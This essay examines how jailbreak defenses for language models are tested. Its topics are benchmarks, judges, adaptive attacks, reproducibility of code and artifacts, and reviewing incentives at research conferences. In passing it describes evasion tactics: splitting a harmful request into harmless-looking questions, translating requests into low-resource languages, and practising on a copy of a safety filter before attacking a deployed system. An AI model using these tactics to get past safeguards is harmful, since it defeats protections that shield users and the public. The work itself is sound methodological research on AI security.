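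Mazeika and colleagues expected people to try optimizing for the benchmark, so they set aside 100 requests for development and told researchers not to adjust attacks or defenses on the other 410. They also tested candidate judges on difficult cases, such as answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many judges from earlier papers did badly on these. Their rules also barred using a judge for the final evaluation of a method if the method had been optimized with that judge.

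JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts. Chao and colleagues also provided a shared threat model, standard system prompts, code for five defenses, a public leaderboard, and an archive of successful jailbreak prompts. They chose not to standardize the attacks and invited researchers to submit adaptive ones.

Both benchmarks made results easier to compare. If two papers use the same requests, judge and answer length, a difference between their results is more likely to come from the defenses. JailbreakBench also tests defenses on harmless requests and allows adaptive attacks, but allowing these attacks produces a strong test only if someone carries them out. A defense that nobody has tried to break may look as good on a leaderboard as one that has survived months of attempts.

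A shared benchmark also brings its design choices into every paper that uses it. A hundred of HarmBench's 400 text requests are for copyrighted material. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* objects that some developers never trained their models to refuse such requests, so a combined score mixes differences in policy with differences in robustness. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, HarmBench's classifier counted as successful 26.8% of the answers that the experts considered unsuccessful, and every paper that uses the classifier inherits this error.

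A team can also easily overfit a fixed benchmark without cheating. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a defense on the same 100 requests, and each version has a true ASR of 5%. If the results vary independently, there is about a 53% chance that at least one version will score 1% or less. The team would naturally choose that version and might believe it was an improvement. Testing it once on fresh requests would usually reveal the mistake, which is why HarmBench separates development from testing. But the test requests are public, and nobody can check how often a team tested on them while it was still adjusting its defense.

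Defenses can fit a benchmark's attacks as well as its requests. Chao and colleagues suggest using their archive of jailbreak prompts as training data for new defenses. This is sensible, but neither those prompts nor others much like them are then a valid test of the defenses trained on them. Image researchers kept their leaderboards somewhat more reliable by excluding defenses that were hard to test, such as those that rely on randomness. JailbreakBench accepts any defense, including randomized ones such as SmoothLLM.

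## Code, models and prompts that others can rerun

A reader who suspects that a result comes from a lenient judge or a bug in the attack code usually has to rerun the experiment to find out. That requires the paper's artifacts, meaning its code, model weights, prompts and data. The word "reproducible" can mean four different things, though people often apply it to any paper that links to a code repository.

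- The code is available if an outsider can download it.
- The code runs if the outsider can get it to finish and produce output.
- The code reproduces the paper if that output matches the published numbers.
- The defense is open to attack if outsiders can send it inputs of their own and see what comes back, preferably with access to the weights.

If a team releases only its attack prompts, the model's saved answers and the scoring script, anyone can recompute its attack success rate (ASR), but nobody can try a new attack. The opposite is true of Cygnet, a closed model that Li and colleagues' testers could still attack through chat. For a defense, being open to new attacks matters most, because a rerun that matches the published ASR only confirms a known lower bound on how often attacks can succeed.

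### How many papers get that far

The most detailed count comes from computer security in general. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 papers that used machine learning and appeared at the four main security conferences from 2013 to 2022. They found code for 298 (40%). They followed each repository's instructions, spent up to an hour fixing problems, and trained models for up to 10 hours where necessary. They accepted any result within 5% of the published one.

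Of the 298 repositories, 56% never ran, 18% ran but lacked settings or outputs needed for a comparison, 4% gave results that differed from the paper's, and 20% reproduced the paper's results. The roughly 60 successes are 8% of the 744 papers. Many of the failures had mundane causes. In 13% of the repositories, the instructions were missing or consisted only of a title. One repository held more than 70 files, with no directions and a disabled main file. The code for a paper that claimed a performance gain ran to the end but printed only "DONE!" A team that allowed more than an hour would probably have reproduced more than 8%.

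Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) assembled a large collection of image defenses for *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether language models can break them unaided. They started with nearly all of 612,495 preprints from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense against adversarial examples. The team dropped papers that didn't link to code, then went through the rest by hand and kept 211 that were definitely defenses, had public code and differed from one another. In this last step they removed dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others, so the number of image defenses with code is higher than 211.

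Carlini and colleagues then tried to run all 211 and succeeded with 46, or 22%. Most of the others failed because they depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions for installing them or training a new model. The team gave up on a defense after a few hours, and stress that a failure doesn't mean the paper is wrong. They were mainly testing whether they could get the code to work, which is easier than matching a published accuracy.

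Code seems to be more common among defenses against backdoors. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues found code for about 80% of the 183 papers they reviewed. Those papers are newer on average than the ones Olszewski and colleagues studied, and come from machine learning conferences as well as security ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues recommend that every backdoor defense paper provide code, and promise to share their own after acceptance. But an "available" artifact may not contain any code. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected 1,892 artifacts from the four main security conferences for 2023 to 2025 and excluded 504 of them, or 27%, because they held no source code.

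Nobody seems to have published a count of how many jailbreak defenses have code that runs or reproduces their papers' results. The closest is a comparison table by Xu and colleagues, which lists code as available for 16 of 20 defenses and 28 of 34 attacks. They chose which methods to include, so the 80% rate for defenses may not be typical, and the table records only whether code is available.

A link can also lead to an empty repository. The November 2026 jailbreak detection paper *Beyond the Prompt* links to a public repository but states that the code is not there yet. Olszewski and colleagues found that about 1% of the papers they examined had promised code or linked to an empty repository, in some cases years earlier. NeurIPS reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution, according to the conference checklist that Zhou and colleagues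 include in their paper on RPO.

Coding agents (language models that write and run programs) have recently made large-scale checks much easier. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event at which 1,221 people used such agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML 2026. An automated judge counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. It found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. The papers cover all of machine learning. Many claims went unconfirmed because artifacts were missing or the agents could run only small tests.

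Code can run and print the expected result without testing anything. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited papers that use language models to confirm software vulnerabilities. In 20 of 30 checks, a paper's code still reported the vulnerability when Chen ran it on a patched version of the software. A similar check for a jailbreak defense is to run the attack code on the undefended model, where it should succeed. Formal artifact evaluation, in which conference volunteers try out the code, mostly doesn't include such checks. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the usual badges certify only that code can produce results, which doesn't establish that it produced the ones in the paper.

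### Rebuilding attacks from their papers

Without a paper's code, another team has to rebuild the method from its description. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three language models to automate this for jailbreak attacks. One turns the paper into a detailed plan, another writes the program, and a third compares the program with the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

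In one study, researchers rebuilt 30 published attacks, 22 with the original code as a reference and 8 from the paper's text alone. They tested each attack against one target model, under conditions as close as possible to those in its paper. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers reported.

That average is close to zero partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The mean absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. Fang and colleagues gave attacks that fell more than 10 points short another round of repairs, but left alone the four that overshot by more than 10. Repairs to the six weakest attacks shrank their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without the repairs, the overall mean would have been roughly 1.5 points below the published figures. An average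 error of about 6 points is still good, and smaller than many of the gaps caused by changing the judge.

The original code made a large difference for some attacks. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without it, and the average ASR was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without, compared with 77.0% in the papers. The code added about 5 points for an attack that consists mainly of a prompt template, but nearly 49 for GTA, which runs over many turns. It supplied details missing from the papers, such as default settings and the exact prompt format. The five included attacks that had already done unusually well when rebuilt with code, so the average benefit of 20 points is probably larger than it would be for most attacks.

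These omissions also affect papers about defenses. A researcher who rebuilt the five attacks from their descriptions would have tested a defense against weaker versions, and might have credited the defense for the attacks' lower success rate.

Fang and colleagues covered only attacks that need no access to the model's weights, so their results don't apply to GCG and similar attacks. They left rebuilding defenses to future work.

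### How missing artifacts shield a defense

People who re-test defenses tend to pick ones they can download. When Abad and colleagues chose 16 backdoor defenses for their experiments, they considered only those with working public code, to avoid mistakes. This is sensible, but it means a team that releases nothing is unlikely to see its defense in such a study.

Anyone who wants to attack a defense whose code isn't public has to build a copy first. The paper may not give the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, the wording of the defense's internal prompts, or the training examples, so the attacker has to guess. If the attack succeeds, the defense's developers can reply that the copy was inaccurate.

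Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack on one of the defenses in their collection is not conclusive evidence against it, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings. The same caution applies to the prompt injection defenses that Zhan and colleagues rebuilt. Rebuilt methods can differ a great deal even when the original code is available. When Fang and colleagues replaced the language model that did the planning, the rebuilt GTA attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. At the ICML event, independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

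A successful attack is weaker evidence against a defense if the attacker had to rebuild the defense instead of running the official code. As a rough illustration, suppose that a defense is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a skilled attacker always breaks a weak one. Suppose also that 30% of rebuilt copies contain a mistake that lets the attacker break the copy even if the original defense is strong. After a successful attack on a copy, the probability that the original is strong is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. If the attacker had used the official code, and the chance of such a mistake were only 2%, the probability would be 0.02/1.02, or 2%.

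An attacker can reduce this doubt by first showing that the copy reproduces the published results against the original attacks, but this requires access to those attacks. The attacker can also ask the original authors to check the work, as Tramèr and colleagues did, but authors who released nothing can decline to answer.

### Commercial models that change

Complete code isn't enough to reproduce an experiment that uses a model hosted on a company's servers. The code requests a model by name, such as "gpt-4o," and the company decides which version responds. A rerun a year later may use a different model under the same name. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a survey of pitfalls in security research with language models, devotes one of its case studies to this kind of ambiguity.

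OpenAI offers dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, and promises not to change them in ways that affect their output. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) note in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. Researchers also can't rerun experiments on a dated version once OpenAI retires it.

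Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat software engineering studies that used OpenAI models. They began with 85 papers on language models from two 2024 conferences and found 18 that used OpenAI's models and seemed to come with complete artifacts. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team ran these several times and checked whether the published values fell within the range expected from variation between runs. None reproduced fully. Two seemed to reproduce in part, and three did not. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to changes in the models, since the old versions may no longer be available for comparison.

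Researchers who use language models may be less likely to share their artifacts. According to *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), 18.6% of language model studies at the main software engineering conference earned a badge for available artifacts, compared with 41.4% of other papers.

Changing models are a particular problem for research on defenses, because the ASR without the defense can change too. Suppose a defense cuts the ASR on a commercial model from 60% to 6%, so it stops 90% of the attacks that would have worked. The company then trains the model to refuse more often, and a year later the ASR is 10% without the defense and 5% with it. The defense now stops only half of the attacks that would have worked, but somebody who reran the code only with the defense could think they had reproduced the original result. If that rerun had given 20%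 instead, they couldn't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the model had become easier to attack.

Testing on an open model as well avoids most of this, because researchers can keep a copy of the weights. Small differences remain. *AdversariaLLM* warns that results can vary between types of hardware even when all random seeds are the same, so its toolbox saves the exact sequence of tokens that the model received at every step. With a commercial model, researchers can at least save every answer, so that others can repeat the judging even if they can't repeat the attack.

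### Reasons to withhold material

The most serious reason to withhold material is that people could misuse it. Anyone who can paste text into a chat window can use a prompt that jailbreaks current models. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system makes known attacks easier to run at scale.

Keeping an attack's code private makes the attack harder to copy, even though the published method already reveals much of it. A program can turn many papers into working attacks in half an hour, but the five attacks rebuilt without code succeeded 20 points less often than those rebuilt with it. Keeping the code private may hinder a casual attacker more than one with time to experiment.

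The danger in releasing these materials comes mostly from the attacks, so authors can release the defense without them. They can publish the defended model or trained filter, its settings, the judge's instructions and the harmless test requests, and keep the successful jailbreaks private. Outsiders then can't check the published attack success rate, but they can test the defense with their own attacks. JBShield was roughly in this position. Xu and colleagues list its code as available. Its developers' modified attack was not public, but Derya and Sunar were still able to break the defense with an attack of their own.

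Releasing the defense also helps attackers. An attacker with a copy of a filter can practice on it unnoticed, then send a company that uses the same filter only the prompts that got past the copy. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a defense should withstand such practice. Researchers who think their defense works only while attackers can't practice on it should say so in the threat model.

Companies have a different reason for secrecy, because competitors could copy their valuable models and filters. The NeurIPS checklist, as reprinted in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025), allows for this by not requiring code, but it calls for some way for other researchers to verify the results. Access to a model on the company's servers is acceptable, even if limited to registered users.

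Outsiders can attack a defense through hosted access, but they can't compute gradients or inspect the filter, so they can't rule out that a stronger attack would work for someone who stole the weights. The company can also read their queries and patch the defense during the test. For a fair test, the company would have to permit attacks, allow enough queries and leave the system unchanged until the testers had finished.

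Developers may also overfit new defenses to published attack prompts, such as those in JailbreakBench's archive. Researchers can guard against this by publishing some of the prompts and keeping the rest for later tests. But then only the people who hold the private prompts can run those tests, and everyone else has to trust them. Adaptive attacks largely avoid the overfitting problem because they are tailored to each defense.

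Staged access is a compromise for material that other researchers need but that is too risky to publish. For example, a team can publish its defense and evaluation code and share the attack prompts on request with researchers who identify themselves. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that releasing code and releasing data are separate commitments, and a team that can't do one may still be able to do the other. Staged access depends on somebody answering the requests. Olszewski and colleagues had to request some artifacts and were still waiting for a few of them months later. A conference or another third party could hold the material instead, so that access wouldn't depend on authors who may have changed jobs or may not want their defense broken.

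Authors who withhold data rarely explain why. Olszewski and colleagues found 269 papers whose authors had not made their data available, and about 90% gave no explanation. Most of the rest cited sensitive data, such as personal information, and a few cited commercial ownership.

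## Why authors and reviewers settle for weak tests

Weak tests are harder to notice when the code is missing, but that doesn't explain why researchers run them or reviewers accept them. One explanation is that authors lose more than they gain by testing carefully. Another is that language models are so hard to test that even honest and able authors would get it wrong.

In a 2020 essay, written after he and three colleagues broke 13 defenses for image classifiers, Carlini named three causes of weak evaluations: proper evaluations are difficult, conferences have too few qualified reviewers, and authors have no incentive to be thorough. He also complained that reviewers prefer sweeping claims to modest ones. The essay is one experienced attacker's account of research on image classifiers and gives few numbers, so each claim needs checking against other evidence.

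### What authors lose by breaking their own defense

Carlini imagines someone who has spent six months building a defense. If they attack it seriously and break it, they have a negative result, which he says conferences don't accept, but if they attack it less seriously and fail, they have a paper they can publish. He doesn't believe anyone sets out to run a bad evaluation. Strong attacks take time, nobody requires them, and authors have other things to do before the deadline.

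A rough calculation shows how lopsided the choice is. Suppose reviewers accept a defense paper with probability *a*, whether or not the test was strong, and a publication is worth *V* to its authors. A share *b* of defenses can be broken. Other researchers re-test a share *r* of published defenses, and a public failure costs the authors *L*. A strong test costs *C* and finds every breakable defense, which the authors then abandon. On average, the two choices are worth

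weak test: *a*(*V* − *brL*)

strong test: *a*(1 − *b*)*V* − *C*

The strong test is worth more only if *rL* > *V* + *C*/(*ab*). If others re-test one published defense in ten, a public failure has to hurt authors more than ten times as much as a publication helps them, even if *C* is zero. The calculation leaves out that many authors test seriously because they want to know whether their defense works. It also holds only if reviewers ignore the quality of the test. If they rejected every paper without a strong test, authors would gain nothing from a weak one.

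Negative results may be easier to publish now than in 2020. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that NeurIPS introduced contribution types in 2026 that formally allow negative results, and that it tells reviewers to judge novelty relative to the type the authors selected. This removes a formal barrier, but few reviewers may be interested in the failure of a defense they had never heard of. Most published negative results concern other people's well-known defenses.

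When a defense partly fails, authors can also keep it, report the worse number and claim less. Derya and Sunar did this with their replacement for JBShield, reporting that their own attack on it succeeded 7% of the time.

The time a strong attack takes doesn't fully excuse weak tests, at least for experts. Carlini and his three colleagues broke the 13 defenses in two months, or under five days per defense, while he imagines that building one takes six months. Those four were unusually skilled, and a newcomer would need longer. But most authors were already spending some time on attacks. Ten of the 13 papers included an adaptive attack, but the attacks were too weak.

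Incentives could still have contributed to these weak tests. When an attack fails, either the defense works or the attack has a bug. Someone who wants to break the defense will keep looking for the bug, while someone who wants the defense to work may accept the result in good faith and stop there. Some mistakes in the 13 papers, such as stopping an attack too early, fit this pattern, but a lack of skill would produce them too, so we can't tell from these cases which was the cause.

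### Too few people to check the work

Carlini estimated that each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers in 2020. He argued that some would reach reviewers who knew little about evaluating defenses, and that a few would be accepted by luck.

A weakly tested defense can get through review by chance. Suppose a quarter of reviewers can spot a weak test, each paper gets four reviewers at random, and one expert is always enough to stop a bad paper. Then 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of papers get no expert reviewer. Rejected authors can also resubmit elsewhere, and over three submissions a weakly tested paper has about a 68% chance of getting at least one panel without an expert. The real figures should be lower because organizers try to match papers to reviewers, but an expert can also be outvoted.

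The conferences have since grown very quickly. The figures below come from the organizers (ICLR, 2026; ICML, 2026; NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025), except for ICML's 2025 total, which comes from Paper Copilot's unofficial tally, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
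| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% |
| ICML | 12,107 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) | 104% |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 128% |

Kim, Lee and Lee report in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* that ICLR grew by 59.8% in 2025. Hiemstra (2026) put the number of ICLR 2027 submissions at 60,000, about three times the 2026 total, though this isn't an official count.

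The number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. ICLR's submissions rose by 68%, while its reviewers rose by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. At four reviews per paper, the average reviewer's load would have gone from 2.5 reviews to 3.6. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that ICML's pool of high-quality reviewers has also grown much more slowly than its submissions.

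There is less evidence about what reviewers know. NeurIPS's program chairs acknowledged that reviewers may not be qualified to judge new topics such as language models, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle while the expert communities are still forming. The chairs had also limited reviewers' bidding for papers, because some people were using it to collude, and relied more on automatic matching, which they think added noise. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer, so those papers added reviewing work but no reviewers. ICLR's chairs warn that beginners may miss common mistakes in experimental design.

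Even a qualified reviewer has little time. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four each. A reviewer who attacked four defenses at the pace of Carlini's team would need almost three weeks. Judging whether the authors' own attack was adequate takes less time, but a reviewer who only reads the paper will miss a bug in the code.

However, growth can't be the original cause, because reviewers were accepting weak tests when the conferences were much smaller. ICLR had 1,950 participants in 2018, about a fifth of its 2026 attendance. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the 2018 conference, and seven failed in whole or in part. The totals also don't show how many reviewers can assess a defense, and that number may have risen, since research on attacks has grown too. Reviewers don't make the final decision, either. At NeurIPS, area chairs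 sometimes found serious problems that the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected papers with high scores as a result.

### Sweeping claims and modest ones

Carlini wrote that defense papers seemed to get accepted only if they claimed to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers with narrower threat models that conferences had kept rejecting. This is hard to check because he didn't name or count them, and rejected papers are easy to overlook.

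The way conferences judge papers makes it plausible that authors and reviewers settle for weak tests. ICLR's chairs say that reviewers assess correctness and significance, and that correctness can take a huge amount of work to verify while significance is a matter of taste. A busy reviewer can see from the abstract that a defense against all jailbreaks would matter more than a defense against gibberish suffixes, but might need a week to find out that the bigger claim is false.

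But papers with fairly modest claims do get accepted, including both of the ICLR 2018 papers whose defenses held up. Reviewers also have good reason to reject some narrow claims, because authors can define a threat model that leaves out exactly the attack that would break their defense. Carlini's complaint applies to threat models that are narrow but realistic, and reviewers may well disagree about which ones those are.

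### What correction earns

Authors would have more reason to avoid weak tests if researchers gained a lot by exposing them. In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said it was important to show people how easily defenses break, because "the people who know it's easy are not going to write the papers." That suggests a lack of reward for such papers, although he didn't say why these people don't write them.

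Carlini also said that, as of about a year earlier, papers he had co-authored had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than everyone else's papers combined. If one person does that much of the work, most other researchers presumably find it unattractive. Carlini's own explanation is that he enjoys breaking defenses and tends to do it first, so other people don't bother. In the previous year, even he had written only two or three papers about breaking particular defenses.

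Carlini's career is evidence against the idea that attack papers bring little recognition. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (2022), he recounts that the first conference he sent his best-known attack paper to rejected it. Reviewers wrote that it had "no real insights" and made very limited contributions. Five years after publication, it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. He gives most of the credit to luck and timing, and calls citations a terrible measure of impact.

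That paper introduced general attacks that others could use on their own models. Correcting a single published result probably earns much less recognition. Large re-examinations do well, though. Nasr and colleagues presented their attacks on 12 defenses at USENIX Security. So attackers have a reason to wait until they can cover several defenses in one big paper, or to pick famous ones, and researchers who publish an obscure defense have little reason to fear a re-examination.

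### The case that the problems are harder

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, an ICML opinion paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini (2026), offer an explanation for weak tests that doesn't depend on bad incentives. They argue that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems that researchers spent a decade failing to solve. Jailbreaks have six of the seven difficulties they list.

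"Harmful" has no formal definition, and even people struggle to apply the term. Someone who isn't an expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce a working one. It is also less clear what the attacker is allowed to do. An attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need to keep it useful for anything except producing the one answer they want.

Image researchers could at least train a model against the strongest attacks within a known limit, which is how the better of the two surviving ICLR 2018 defenses worked. Jailbreak defenders have no such limit, so they train on the attacks they know about, or add filters and random changes. Rando and colleagues object that nobody can analyze the security of the resulting defenses in well-defined terms. Evaluators then have to rely on fallible judges, weak automated attacks and commercial models that change without notice.

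There is good evidence that honest and able researchers get these tests wrong. Zhang and colleagues had no defense to promote, yet a bug made their 100 tries nearly identical. *AdversariaLLM* fixed errors that had weakened GCG for everyone who used the old code, regardless of what results they wanted.

But this explanation doesn't work for image defenses, where authors ran weak tests even though the goal was clear and the attacks were good. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* reports that later researchers often broke those defenses with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses came out. It blames the weak tests on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers. For language models, however, it accepts that following the old best practices is generally not enough, and that adaptive testing takes a lot of human effort. So the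 added difficulty can explain why testing got worse, but not why it was already weak.

Rando and colleagues respond to four opposing views. One is that the problems only look harder because researchers have become more ambitious. Limiting attackers to tiny pixel changes was always a stand-in for real security, and researchers could have set similar limits for text, such as a maximum prefix length, but mostly chose to face unrestricted attackers. Rando and colleagues would like more work on such limited problems, since a field that can't solve them has little hope of solving bigger ones. The disagreement is mostly about what to study, and both sides could accept that tests are now harder to run well.

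Another view is that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier has to apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole but never to a cat, whereas a language model should simply never explain how to build explosives. But an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it isn't obvious which questions the model should refuse. Some newer defenses look for signs of harm in the model's internal state, but better attacks eventually defeated similar detectors for images.

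A third argument is that perfect robustness isn't needed, because companies can stack several safeguards, keep the details secret and make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this approach has clearly protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't test such systems rigorously and that similar secrecy has led to serious breaches in the past.

The last view is that newer models show real progress because they are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack, but they think models have barely improved against the worst one, since most still produce harmful answers under some attack. Carlini said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that 70% accuracy under attack means an attacker should try four times. If the tries were independent, the attacker would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

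Progress on average attacks is large: the role-play prompt that nearly always worked on Vicuna never worked on GPT-4o. Asking only whether some attack still works also misses increases in the time an attack takes. Skilled testers needed 13.9 minutes on average for a successful attack on Circuit Breakers. If the same people needed two weeks against a later model, it would still "produce harmful generations under attacks," but it would be much harder to misuse. Rando and colleagues are right that nobody can be sure how much of this progress is real while the tests are poor. But that is a reason to be uncertain about the worst case, not to say, as they do, that it has barely improved.

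### Attack papers have incentives too

Researchers who write about attacks also need impressive results. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* criticizes the emphasis on record success rates against commercial models at the expense of open research that others can repeat and compare. ChatGPT is so well known that researchers who attack it don't have to explain why their target matters, as they would with a little-known defense.

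When researchers attack a company's deployed system instead, fewer people are trying to break published defenses, and the results are hard to check once the company changes its model. Rando and colleagues still think that when the possible harm is clear and immediate, it is worth showing that a deployed system can fail, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely.

Attack papers benefit from choices that make a defense look worse, such as a lenient judge or many attempts. But the resulting inflated attacks can later make defenses look good. For example, if a defense paper tests the attack that translates requests into languages like Zulu, measures success by string matching, and reports that the defense stops it, most of the attacks counted as stopped were harmless translations.

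Chasing a higher success rate can also make an attack less useful for testing. Carlini regrets how complicated his attack was. It ran for 10,000 steps and repeated a search over its settings 20 times, and each added component improved the results by only about 5%. Another group later used plain gradient descent. He considers their version better because it was simpler, and because researchers who use all their ingenuity to break an undefended model have none left for adapting the attack to a defense. Reviewers who expect each new attack to beat the last one by a few points push authors toward more complicated attacks.

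People who have built a career on breaking defenses aren't neutral about whether defenses break, because a successful attack gets them papers and invitations and a failed one gets them very little. They also choose which defenses to attack and when to give up. Much of the evidence comes from the same few people. Carlini co-wrote the re-examinations of 2018, 2020 and 2025 and the ICML paper arguing that the field isn't making progress, so the four are not independent opinions.

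A biased attacker can still produce a sound result if other people can verify it. Anyone can feed an altered image to a classifier and see the wrong label, and for 12 of the 13 papers re-examined in 2020, the original researchers confirmed the new figures for their own defenses. Jailbreaks are harder to verify because somebody has to judge the answers, so attackers have a good reason to publish or share those answers. Other groups, including Li and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues, have found large gaps between original and later results.

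Before the 2020 study, Carlini expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved, and he wrote afterwards that he still believed in the research. He and Rando now work at Anthropic, which sells language models and would gain if people believed that newer models were secure, so commercial interest doesn't explain their pessimism. That doesn't make them neutral, and I would trust their demonstrations that a particular defense fails more than their impression of the whole field, because the impression depends on which defenses they chose to examine.

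### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose somebody released a free program that adapted a strong attack to any defense overnight. If authors use weak tests mainly because strong ones are difficult to run, they would start using the program and the gains they report would shrink. If incentives are the main problem, many would leave it out or run it on weak settings until reviewers asked for it. In the calculation above, the program removes *C*, but an author whose defense breaks still loses the publication.

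No such program exists for language model defenses as far as the published record shows, though *AutoAdvExBench* was designed to measure whether AI can do this for image defenses. Some improvements are already easy, however. Allowing ten attempts per request instead of one takes more computation but hardly any skill, and comparing a defense with random refusal takes no new experiments. Difficulty therefore poorly explains why authors leave these out. Incentives may be the reason, or authors may just be copying the tests in earlier papers.

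A second way to separate the explanations is to compare how hard authors attack their own defense with how hard they attack a rival's. If they lack skill, both attacks should be weak, but if incentives matter, they should find the rival's bugs more often than their own. Derya and Sunar spent more computation attacking their own defense than attacking JBShield, which is evidence against the incentive explanation, but one pair of authors is too small a sample to rule it out.

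Re-tests by people with nothing at stake would also help if those people had about the same skills and time as the original authors. Most re-tests so far don't meet that condition. Carlini broke one image defense from IEEE Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, in an hour or two by going through a long list of failures he had seen before. The defense was weak, but its authors might not have found the problem as quickly.

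The premises about reviewers may be the easiest to test, because ICLR makes its reviews public, including those of rejected papers. Researchers could collect every jailbreak defense paper submitted there over several years and record whether it included an adaptive attack, what attack success rate it reported, how broad its claims were, and whether any reviewer asked for a stronger test. If papers with thorough tests and worse results were rejected more often than similar papers with weak tests and better results, Carlini's account would have much firmer support. If reviewers regularly asked for adaptive attacks and authors tried and failed to build good ones, the difficulty explanation would look stronger. The data would still omit defenses that authors broke and never submitted.

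## What computer security conferences do differently

The reviewing problems described so far come mostly from machine learning conferences. Papers on jailbreaks also appear at the four main computer security conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, ACM CCS and NDSS. Security researchers are used to thinking about attackers, so their reviewers might catch weak tests that machine learning reviewers miss.

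### Norms and written rules

Security researchers expect a defense paper to state its threat model, and by Kerckhoffs's principle they assume that the attacker knows the design. They count breaking a system as a contribution, even if the paper does nothing else. They also publish "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) papers, which compare and re-examine earlier work, sometimes with new experiments. IEEE S&P has included SoK papers since 2010 and USENIX Security since 2024, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a site that collects them. Security conferences also offer artifact evaluation for accepted papers.

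The conferences have put only some of these norms in writing. The table below draws on USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), ACM CCS's *Call for Papers*, IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, NDSS's 2027 call, and NeurIPS's 2026 handbook and calls. NeurIPS represents machine learning conferences here, but ICML and ICLR set their own rules, which may differ.

| | USENIX Security 2026 | ACM CCS 2026 | IEEE S&P 2026 | NDSS 2027 | NeurIPS 2026 |
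|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | expected in papers on the security of machine learning | required in the machine learning security track, unless authors justify leaving it out | no rule | no rule | no rule |
| Papers about earlier work | SoK and replication papers | no SoK papers | SoK papers | SoK papers | negative results, analyses of existing methods |
| Code at submission | required, or an explanation | required within three days, or an explanation | strongly encouraged | no rule | encouraged |
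| Checks on code | availability mandatory, the rest optional | optional | optional | optional | a checklist that authors fill in |

USENIX and ACM CCS list the same four points for a threat model: who the attacker is, which parts of the system are exposed, how general the attack is, and how practical it is. ACM CCS also wants a plausible scenario and an evaluation that matches it, and rejects papers that consist of "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes." This would exclude a paper that only lists prompts that happened to work on a chatbot.

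These points fit attack papers better than defense papers. A paper proposing a jailbreak defense could meet all four by describing an attacker who runs GCG unchanged. ACM CCS and NDSS don't require authors to attack their own defense adaptively, and neither do USENIX's instructions for machine learning papers or IEEE S&P's instructions for preparing a submission. Adaptive testing is the most important norm for a jailbreak defense, but it therefore depends on what individual reviewers ask for.

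IEEE S&P welcomes "attacks with novel insights, techniques, or results" and lists new attacks on machine learning systems as a separate topic. USENIX invites papers on attacks that include jailbreaks and prompt injection. But breaking a published defense often requires no new technique, as Tramèr and colleagues found in their study of 13 image defenses, so a reviewer who wants novelty could still reject a paper that breaks one. USENIX's replication category suits this work better because it covers papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results."

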